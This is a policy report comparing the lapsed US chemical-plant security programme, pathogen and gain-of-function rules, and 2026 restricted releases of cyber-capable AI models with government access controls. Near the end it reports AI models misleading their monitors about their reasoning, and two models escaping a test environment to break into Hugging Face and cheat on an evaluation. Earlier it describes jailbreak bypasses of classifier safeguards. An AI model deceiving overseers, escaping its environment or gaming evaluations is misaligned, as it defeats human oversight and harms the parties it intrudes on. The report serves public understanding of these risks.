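Congress had exempted several kinds of site, including waterworks and sewage plants. In 2019 DHS estimated that the exemptions left out more than 9,700 high-risk sites, almost three times as many as the programme covered.

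### How workers were checked against the watch list

A company can check a job applicant's criminal record or credit history, but it can't search the government's terrorist watch list. The programme gave high-risk sites a way to have people checked if they could reach dangerous chemicals or critical equipment without an escort. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from the auditors who work for Congress, describes four options:

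- The site could send names and birth dates to the government, which compared them with the list and kept checking for as long as the person had access.
- It could rely on another DHS programme that had already vetted the person, such as the one for drivers of hazardous cargo.
- It could electronically verify a transport worker's identity card.
- It could look at a badge from a federal vetting programme. This was the weakest option, since a guard might not notice that a badge was fake or that the government had revoked it.

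DHS did not start the checks until December 2015 for the sites at greatest risk, and July 2019 for the rest. By July 2023 it had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watch list. Running the checks cost the government about $500,000 a year, or roughly $300,000 per match. A match does not prove that someone was planning an attack, but the cost seems low if even one of the 13 was.

### Seventeen years of short renewals

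Congress created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme in a spending bill and authorised it for three years. Shea (2014) reports in *Charting a Path Forward for the Chemical Facilities Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* that inspectors first visited a site to approve its security plan in July 2010. This was nine months after the original three years would have ended, so Congress had to decide on the first renewal before it could know whether the programme worked.

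| When Congress acted | Type of law | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Yearly spending bill | October 2009 |
| 2009 to 2014 | A series of spending bills | October 2014, after the extension of January 2014 |
| December 2014 | A law of its own | Four years later |
| January 2019 | A law of its own | April 2020 |
| March 2020 | Pandemic relief act | July 23, 2020 |
| July 2020 | A law of its own | July 27, 2023 |

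The later dates come from *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, a web page of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme. CISA states there that "chemical security is not a temporary issue", which is hard to reconcile with Congress twice extending the programme for less than a year and a half. President Trump signed the 2020 extension one day before the previous term ended.

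The expiry date led to one serious revision, in 2014, after the department's inspector general criticised slow reviews and poor management. Most of the other renewals only postponed the expiry. Companies disliked these short extensions because they plan security spending years ahead, and CISA asked for longer terms for the same reason.

### One senator's objection

On July 25, 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years. Two days before the programme was due to expire, Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, which was enough to block the request because unanimous consent fails if any senator objects.

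Paul gave several reasons in his speech, published in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). He said that the responsible committee had held no hearing on whether the programme worked, and that owners and their insurers already had good reason to protect expensive plants. He argued that big companies liked the rules because compliance costs kept small ones out of the business. He also said that GAO had found that much of the programme duplicated the work of other agencies.

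The complaint about hearings was fair, but the claim about duplication went too far. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), GAO had compared eight other federal programmes with the standards and found that six had some overlapping requirements for certain sites. GAO had also found gaps where exempt sites might face no such rules.

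Paul offered to allow the extension if the Senate added another of his bills, which would have auditors check every new proposal for overlap with existing programmes. Peters refused to add a bill about "the inside workings of Congress" that several committees still had doubts about. The Senate could have passed the extension without Paul's consent, but that would have taken several days, and members were about to leave for the August recess. The programme expired at the end of July 27.

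Few people expected the lapse to last. *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (Axios, 2023) predicted a renewal by September. Mark Green, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, had asked GAO to study what would happen if the programme ended. He told Bloomberg Government, "I guess we'll find out this way" (*Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*).

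### What the lapse cost

Paul predicted that "nobody will notice", because companies would not tear down fences they had already built. He was probably right about the fences, but people still have to watch the alarms and cameras, and no private company can replace the watch-list check. Industry representatives and CISA officials both told GAO that losing the check was the biggest problem since the lapse.

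CISA had been checking about 9,000 names a month. Murray (2023), then the agency's head of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that companies had probably given 36,000 unchecked people access in the first four months, and that the programme would likely have caught someone on the list in that time. This is roughly consistent with the earlier rate of 13 matches among 500,000 people, or one in about 38,000. At the same pace, the government would have checked some 360,000 more names by the end of November 2026 and found about nine matches.

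The agency also stopped its inspections. CISA's *2024 Chemical Security Seminars* (2024) put the number of inspections missed in the first year at 1,650. About 35 percent of past inspections had found something the site had to fix, so at that rate inspectors would have found problems on nearly 600 of the missed visits. CISA no longer knows where all the dangerous chemicals are, because new sites don't have to report them.

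These figures measure only lost activity. CISA has never formally assessed how the lapse affected security, and GAO could not do so instead because CISA no longer keeps the old inspection data in a usable form. GAO's report describes no attack made possible by the lapse. But attacks of this kind were also rare while the programme existed, so three years without a reported attack are weak evidence that it was unnecessary.

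The personal data remained after the programme lapsed, and hackers broke into the programme's online system six months later, in January 2024. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by March 2025 CISA still could not say whether anyone had misused the records of 506,191 people.

### Why Congress has not revived it

Supporters tried again in 2024, when two Senate committee chairs considered adding the programme to the yearly defence bill, according to the consultancy ALL4, and Congress had kept its funding in place in case it returned. In 2025 Paul became chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. Political Wire's *Paul Emerges as a Roadblock to Homeland Security Efforts* (2026) quotes a Politico report that calls him "a nearly immovable roadblock" to even bipartisan bills. The programme was still lapsed in November 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program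 Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

Meanwhile the administration dismantled much of what a revived programme would need. In its fiscal 2026 budget, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2026), it gave the expiry as a reason to cut inspectors and abolish ChemLock, CISA's voluntary advice service for chemical sites. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year. An extension in September 2023 would have put about 100 inspectors back to work within days, but by late 2026 Congress would have to pay to hire and train new ones.

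The programme lapsed without a replacement. GAO recommended that CISA at least offer watch-list checks to companies that want them, but DHS refused in August 2026, citing privacy, legal questions and cost. It said ChemLock and similar help were enough. Murray had written in 2023 that ChemLock was "in no way a replacement", and CISA has since stopped most of its site visits.

The lapse was an accident for most of Congress, but not for Paul, who had used the deadline to bargain, much as Wyden later did over section 702.

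### From a mail-order plague sample to the select agent rules

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial collection in Maryland. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The supplier sent the vials but became suspicious when Harris phoned to complain about the delay, and the police later found them in his car. Owning plague bacteria was legal, so prosecutors had to rely on the lies in the order. Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud and received probation.

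Congress closed the gap in three steps:

1. An antiterrorism law of April 1996 told the health department to list dangerous pathogens and toxins, now called select agents, and to regulate their transfer. From 1997, laboratories had to register before they shipped or received one. A laboratory that already had anthrax in its freezer and never sent it anywhere did not have to register.
2. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people. The PATRIOT Act, passed that October, made it a crime for certain people to possess select agents, including those with serious criminal convictions and citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. Unlike many of the act's surveillance powers, this section had no expiry date.
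3. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 required everyone who possesses a select agent to register and ordered background checks. It also gave the agriculture department similar powers over diseases of animals and crops.

The House passed the 2002 act by 425 votes to 1, and the chemical-plant extension in 2023 by almost the same margin. The two programmes had opposite outcomes, and the obvious difference is that only the chemical programme needed repeated renewal. The comparison isn't perfect, because the pathogen rules cover a few hundred laboratories, many of which depend on federal money, while the chemical rules covered thousands of businesses. But if the 2002 act had needed a vote every few years, a single senator could have held up its renewal too.

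### Registration, FBI checks and the two-year review

An organisation that wants to work with a select agent registers with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the agriculture department. It names an official responsible for following the rules, writes plans for security and accidents, and accepts inspections. It must report any theft, loss or release. Registration lasts up to three years.

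Everyone needs FBI clearance before getting access. The FBI searches criminal, immigration and terrorism databases for the disqualifying facts that Congress listed, and repeats the check at least every three years. Since 2012, people who work with the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus and anthrax, have also needed an assessment by their employer, meant to catch warning signs that are not in any database.

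The law has no end date, but officials must review the list of agents at least every two years. In 2012 they removed several, including the fungi that cause valley fever and a herpes virus carried by monkeys, and added the SARS virus.

Removing a pathogen from the list of controlled agents can take years, as it did for *Brucella*, bacteria that infect cattle, bison, elk and occasionally people. They are common in wildlife around Yellowstone National Park, so a terrorist could find them without a laboratory, but the controls made it very hard to test vaccines on large animals outdoors. Officials proposed removing three species from the list in January 2016, dropped the proposal a year later and removed them in January 2025.

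Trimming the controls this way relaxes them where they do the least good, without putting the whole system at risk. It doesn't settle whether the system is worth having, because nobody has to consider that to make the changes.

### What the pathogen rules cost and what they prevented

The best-known estimate of how the new laws affected research comes from a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. The number of papers and researchers had grown, although many scientists had feared a decline. But each million dollars of American research funding produced far fewer papers than before, as if the research had become two to five times as expensive.

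The rules probably caused only part of that rise. Biodefence funding grew enormously after 2001, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money often gets less from each extra dollar. Some of the money also went into new secure laboratories, which take years to produce papers.

The security benefit is harder to measure. Harris could not legally get plague bacteria today, because a private person without a real laboratory could not register. The rules offer less protection against a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, had sent the 2001 letters. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the murderer kept access to dangerous pathogens for years after the 2002 act, because the database search finds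 only past offences and Ivins had no criminal record.

Registration has not prevented serious mistakes. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army site in Utah had been shipping live anthrax that it believed was dead for about a decade. The site was registered, but many of the recipients did not know they needed to be.

### The 2014 research pause and what replaced it

The select agent rules control who may hold a pathogen, and separate policies cover experiments that could make one more dangerous. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, but it lasted a year.

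In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better able to spread through the air between mammals. The pause was to last until the government had a policy for judging such work. It affected 21 projects at first, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, later let ten of them go ahead.

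NIH lifted the 2014 funding pause on December 19, 2017, the day the health department adopted a review process. Under this process, a panel of officials weighed the risks and benefits of each proposal before the department funded it. Researchers affected by the pause could get funding again, but only with permission that other virologists did not need. Both of the laboratories behind the ferret experiments later got approval. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years. Critics thought that funding officials were sending it too few, and objected that it met in secret.

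In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", at least until the new policy was ready. The 2014 pause had covered three kinds of virus, but the 2025 order's definition can apply to any infectious agent or toxin. In July 2025, NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis.

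The 120-day deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy, and the researchers waiting for one can't make officials act faster. The 2014 pause lasted more than three years under a similar condition. Since that pause began, federal funders have always had some special restriction on these experiments, although no single version has lasted eight years.

Paul, the senator who blocked the chemical programme as needless regulation, has also tried to make the restriction permanent. He sponsored the Risky Research Review Act, which would create an independent board with the power to stop federal funding for dangerous biological research. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2, according to its *Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee Advances Legislation and Nominations*.

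## Restricted releases of AI models run by the developers

Congress or the president could end the American controls on chemicals and pathogens, but when an AI developer restricts its own model, the same company judges the danger, chooses the users and decides when to lift the restriction. OpenAI lifted its first well-known restriction, on its GPT-2 model, within nine months, but the restrictions that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2026 have carried over from each model to the next.

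### GPT-2 in 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write fairly convincing English after training on text from about eight million web pages. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers set during training), and held back the full version, with 1.5 billion.

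OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and looked for misuse between releases. It published a model with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on November 5. It also gave some research groups early access so they could study how convincing the models' text was and how well software could detect it.

By November 2019, OpenAI had found no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. Researchers at Cornell had found that readers considered the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public. Holding the full model back would have achieved little by then, because two researchers from Brown University had published their own replication of it in August.

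OpenAI could not have restored this restriction later, since anyone could download and keep the files. From 2020 it offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers, and until November 2021 people had to join a waiting list. OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons for this. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a user or change the rules at any time, and Anthropic and OpenAI have kept that power over their restricted models of 2026.

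### What Mythos Preview could do and who got it

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview, along with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to it for defensive security work. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the software's developers hadn't known about. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

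Mythos Preview was also far better than earlier models at turning flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model had done this only twice in several hundred attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract publicity, but thought the caution was justified this time. Willison traced what looked like the OpenBSD repair in the system's public code and found that the surrounding lines were indeed about 27 years old. Maintainers of other widely used software had also begun to receive many good AI-written reports of flaws. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that some security experts were less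 impressed, because many of the flaws AI tools find are not new or easy to exploit. Even so, the evidence of danger was much stronger than it had been for GPT-2.

The first partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, it charged $25 per million tokens (chunks of text) of input and $125 per million of output, about five times the price of its Opus models, which anyone could buy.

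According to Quartz (2026), a few people used the model without permission on the first day of the restriction, and Anthropic said it had traced the breach to an outside vendor's systems and found that it went no further.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications.

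### How Anthropic chose partners and when it would widen access

Anthropic described its selection criteria only in general terms. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement did not list. Neither the April nor the June announcement explained how Anthropic chose among organisations that met these conditions. Maintainers of open-source software could apply, but the announcements described no way for a hospital or a water company to do so.

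Anthropic did not name the new members in June either, though Hitachi, the British telecoms company BT and several security firms announced that they were taking part, SecurityWeek reported. The partners had signed confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic said the partners had asked for. In May, after a congressman asked Anthropic to reconsider these terms, it let partners tell outsiders what they had learned about threats, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

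Anthropic never gave a date for wider access. In April it said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to eventually offer models of that class to all its users, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. That condition was factual, but Anthropic set no measurable standard for it and would alone judge whether it had been met.

On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On June 9 it announced that its safeguards were ready and released a Mythos-class model to the public. Without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had passed testing that week or Anthropic had become more willing to accept the risk.

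### Fable and Mythos, one model with two sets of safeguards

The public version, Claude Fable 5, and the restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, shared one underlying model, as did the later 5.2 versions. Fable had an extra layer of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. The classifiers also checked for attempts to copy Fable's abilities by training another model on its answers.

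According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In the company's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks, but the tests did not include attempts to get around the classifiers. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that would reliably defeat the safeguards, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

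Organisations with access to Mythos Preview could switch to Mythos 5, which had the hacking safeguards removed and cost less than half as much. Anthropic also planned a third configuration for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the hacking safeguards kept.

After nine weeks, the public could therefore use this class of model for ordinary work, but still had no access to the abilities that had caused the restriction. A security tester whom Anthropic had not selected in April could now use Fable to write software, but if the tester asked for help breaking into a client's network, Opus 4.8 would answer instead.

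Anthropic then made the classifiers less intrusive. Version 5.1, released in September, was expected to trigger 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60 percent fewer on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Help Net Security reported that version 5.2, released in November, cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. If these figures are comparable, Fable 5.2 blocks roughly a sixth as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did for those users, and less than a tenth as many biology requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as in the previous version, which would mean that most of the requests it stopped blocking were harmless.

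When a user's cybersecurity request is blocked, Opus 4.8 still answers it, as it did in June, while the restricted version has improved twice. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding flaws. So the gap between vetted users and everyone else has grown on these requests.

The dangerous abilities are also no longer confined to Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test in which models had to rediscover 1,829 published software flaws. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, found 81.3 percent of them with its safeguards off, and Mythos 5.1 found 78.3 percent. Anthropic therefore controls access to these abilities mainly through its safeguard settings, which it can loosen for one group of users without releasing a different model.

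### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI had started vetting users two months before Project Glasswing. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own safety rules. Its classifiers sent suspicious requests to an older model (OpenAI, *Cyber Safety*), as Fable's later did. Because this rerouting also hindered legitimate security work, OpenAI set up Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could apply through an OpenAI representative. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

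On April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI added more access tiers and a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued for "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, and against having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

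That criticism of Glasswing came from a competitor, but it was fair, because Glasswing chose its members by hand. But OpenAI also chose who got access when it first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. An identity check can't establish whether applicants mean well, so access to the most permissive models seems to require some judgement about the user.

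OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, leaves much room for such judgement. Under Daybreak Blue, some ordinary models refuse fewer requests for defensive work. Daybreak Red gives users access to the special cyber models for authorised attacks on their own systems. Paying customers have no right to admission. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and risk, as well as their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a largely subjective criterion.

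Daybreak has also become less useful to individuals as the models have improved. Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red reduces them on the newer and stronger GPT-6.2 models. A freelance researcher who passed every check available to individuals would therefore still get the standard safeguards on OpenAI's best models.

### From selected partners to applications

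On August 21, Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos inside its code-scanning product, Claude Security. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) says the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. Someone who receives only a list of flaws and patches can't ask the model to write an attack.

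Then, on October 6, Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had covered only weaker models. The programme now has three tiers:

- Defense Access is for tasks such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that test security by attacking systems with permission. They need evidence such as professional accreditation, and their staff need background checks. Up to 75 people per organisation can have access.
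- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers. It is limited to 25 people per organisation, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) details the evidence each kind of applicant needs. For example, a small testing firm without accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can show recent work. Anthropic published far less detail about Glasswing. A freelance bug hunter was unlikely to get access to Mythos in April, but could apply in October with a passport and a paid subscription.

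| | Project Glasswing | Cyber Verification Program since October | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Anthropic selected organisations | Organisations and individuals apply | Organisations and individuals apply; no individual applications for Red |
| After a refusal | No procedure announced | May reapply after seven days | No appeal procedure in the access rules |
| Use limits | Defensive work on important software | Own systems; serving customers needs separate approval | Own systems or ones the user has permission to test; no use for customers |
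| End of the restriction | No date | No date; covers future models | No date; OpenAI retires individual models |

Before October, the Anthropic programme had an appeal form. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* acknowledged that the company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Under the new rules, rejected applicants can reapply after a week, ideally with better evidence. Reapplying may well be quicker than appealing, but it is less useful to someone who sent the right evidence the first time. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a member's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

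Glasswing's members kept their access by moving to Specialized Access, so their separate programme ended only in name. For everyone else, the October change made access much easier to get, but it also made the restriction more durable. In April Anthropic had restricted a single model and presented this as a response to an urgent problem. The verification programme covers "new models moving forward", so the company now has a standing system that it can apply to each new Mythos model.

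### The restricted releases of 2026

| Date | Model | Stated reason | Who had access | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | Skill at finding and exploiting flaws; safeguards not ready | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Succeeded by Mythos 5; never public |
| April 14 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Trained to refuse less security work | Vetted security firms, organisations and researchers | No longer among the models OpenAI lists for Daybreak |
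| By May 11 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Fewer refusals | Highest tier, by invitation | Existing users only; OpenAI will remove the API version on February 1, 2027 |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Hacking and biology risks | Glasswing partners | Succeeded by Mythos 5.1; public version is Fable 5 |
| Launch date unclear | GPT-5.6 Cyber | Fewer refusals | Daybreak Red organisations | Still restricted |
| September 1 | Mythos 5.1 | Hacking and biology risks | Vetted partners, then verified applicants | Still restricted; public version is Fable 5.1 |
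| By October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Unclear | Selected users | Unclear |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 | Hacking and biology risks | Verified applicants | Still restricted; public version is Fable 5.2 |
| By November 10 | GPT-6 Cyber | Fewer refusals | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | Still restricted |

The companies' pages confirm the dates for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4-Cyber and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms the date for Mythos 5.1. The date for Mythos 5.2 comes from press reports such as Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). For two OpenAI models, the table gives the latest possible date. Vaughan (2026) described GPT-5.5-Cyber as available on May 11 in a personal blog post, *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI*, and Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* called GPT-6 Cyber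 new on November 10. The government had asked for OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 in June, so the table omits it.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is the least certain case. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on October 28, when only selected users could use it. Google may have restricted access for security reasons or as part of an ordinary early preview, so the release is poor evidence that a third company has adopted the same practice.

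None of the eight Anthropic and OpenAI models appears to have gone from restricted access to being available to everyone with the same freedom. When a model left the restricted tier, a newer restricted model had taken its place. GPT-2's restriction ended differently, partly because its text turned out to be less harmful than OpenAI had feared. Developers have so far had no such reassurance about the cyber models, because each new one finds flaws that the last one missed. Restricting each new model may therefore be the right decision, but it makes restriction a recurring arrangement. Eight months is too short to show how long that arrangement will last.

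### The debate over keeping models inside the company

Axios reported on November 24 that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating a much stricter limit, which would keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the safety problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

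Glasswing was a response to Anthropic's fear in April of what people would do with Mythos, a risk it could reduce by checking who they were. In November these employees feared what the models themselves might do, and checking users does not reduce that risk. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat, and some of the most advanced internal models reportedly gave misleading accounts of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

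Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported another option, which was to let outsiders use such models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Claude Security customers use Mythos in a similar way. This option would limit what users could ask for, but the companies would still have to control the model behind the application.

Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. An incident OpenAI had already acknowledged illustrates Anthropic's point about internal models. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted.

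Internal use would also be harder for outsiders to follow than the programmes of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI publish prices, application rules and retirement dates for their restricted models because they want customers to use them. They would have no commercial reason to publish any of this for a model only their own staff could use.

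## US government control of access to frontier AI models in 2026

At the start of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided who could use their restricted models. By the end of June, the US government had forced Anthropic to switch off two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of its newest models to about 20 customers. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, but officials kept a role in later releases through an executive order, promises from Anthropic and a nonpublic framework.

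### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on June 2, a month after he backed away from an expected version over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop the classified hacking tests that set the threshold for a covered frontier model, and to design the framework for the 30-day early look and for jointly choosing trusted partners. Developers can ask whether a model still in development would be covered, and officials must protect the secrets and intellectual property of any developer that gives them access.

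The 30 days of government access come before the release to trusted partners. Some news reports have wrongly described them as coming before the public launch. If a company gave officials the full 30 days and then spent another month testing with partners, the public would get the model about two months after the government did.

Officials have their own reasons to care who the partners are, since a company choosing them on its own might overlook organizations like rural hospitals. Trump's order also tells the government's cybersecurity agency to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

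The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from using the order as a basis for licensing, but it protects developers less than it seems to because another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. These included the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used ten days later.

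The order has no end date, and the instruction to "maintain" the tests suggests that Trump meant the system to last. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements had already let the National Institute of Standards and Technology see major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The order's main additions were the classified threshold and the joint choice of partners. Three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry so that their own staff could widely use the most advanced models, which makes the government a customer for these models as well as a reviewer.

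### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners on June 9. American and British officials reviewed Fable before its launch, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on June 12 Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. The requirement would apply "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported from a copy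 seen by Bloomberg.

The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

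Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls after Anthropic refused.

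Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up minor, already known flaws. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers. In later tests, every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable.

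Those tests are good evidence that the Amazon researchers had not uncovered any special danger. They don't fully rule out the possibility that a bypass found so soon after the launch was the first of several. But Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre had examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, experts in the department that imposed the controls thought highly of the safeguards that had supposedly failed.

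The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that there had been "significant progress" and dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations, including their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. The Indian Express reported that the list included more than 100 companies and institutions. On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls.

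| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public | A small group of Anthropic's partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From July 1 | The public | Approved American organisations, with other partners to follow |

For four days, the government's list of approved Mythos users had the force of law, although under Trump's order the joint choice of partners was supposed to be voluntary. The government did not explain how it had drawn up the list. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, objected that "no one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded".

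The public regained access to Fable with one more safeguard, a new classifier Anthropic had trained that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### The promises that outlasted the controls

In his letter of June 30, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic. It would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement was more detailed:

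- Officials' early access to frontier models extends to the safeguards, and Anthropic assigns technical staff to work with them during testing.
- Anthropic quickly tells officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, lets them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and sends them its threat reports before publishing them.
- It takes part in the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws.
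- It sets up teams for joint research and gives the government computing power for testing.
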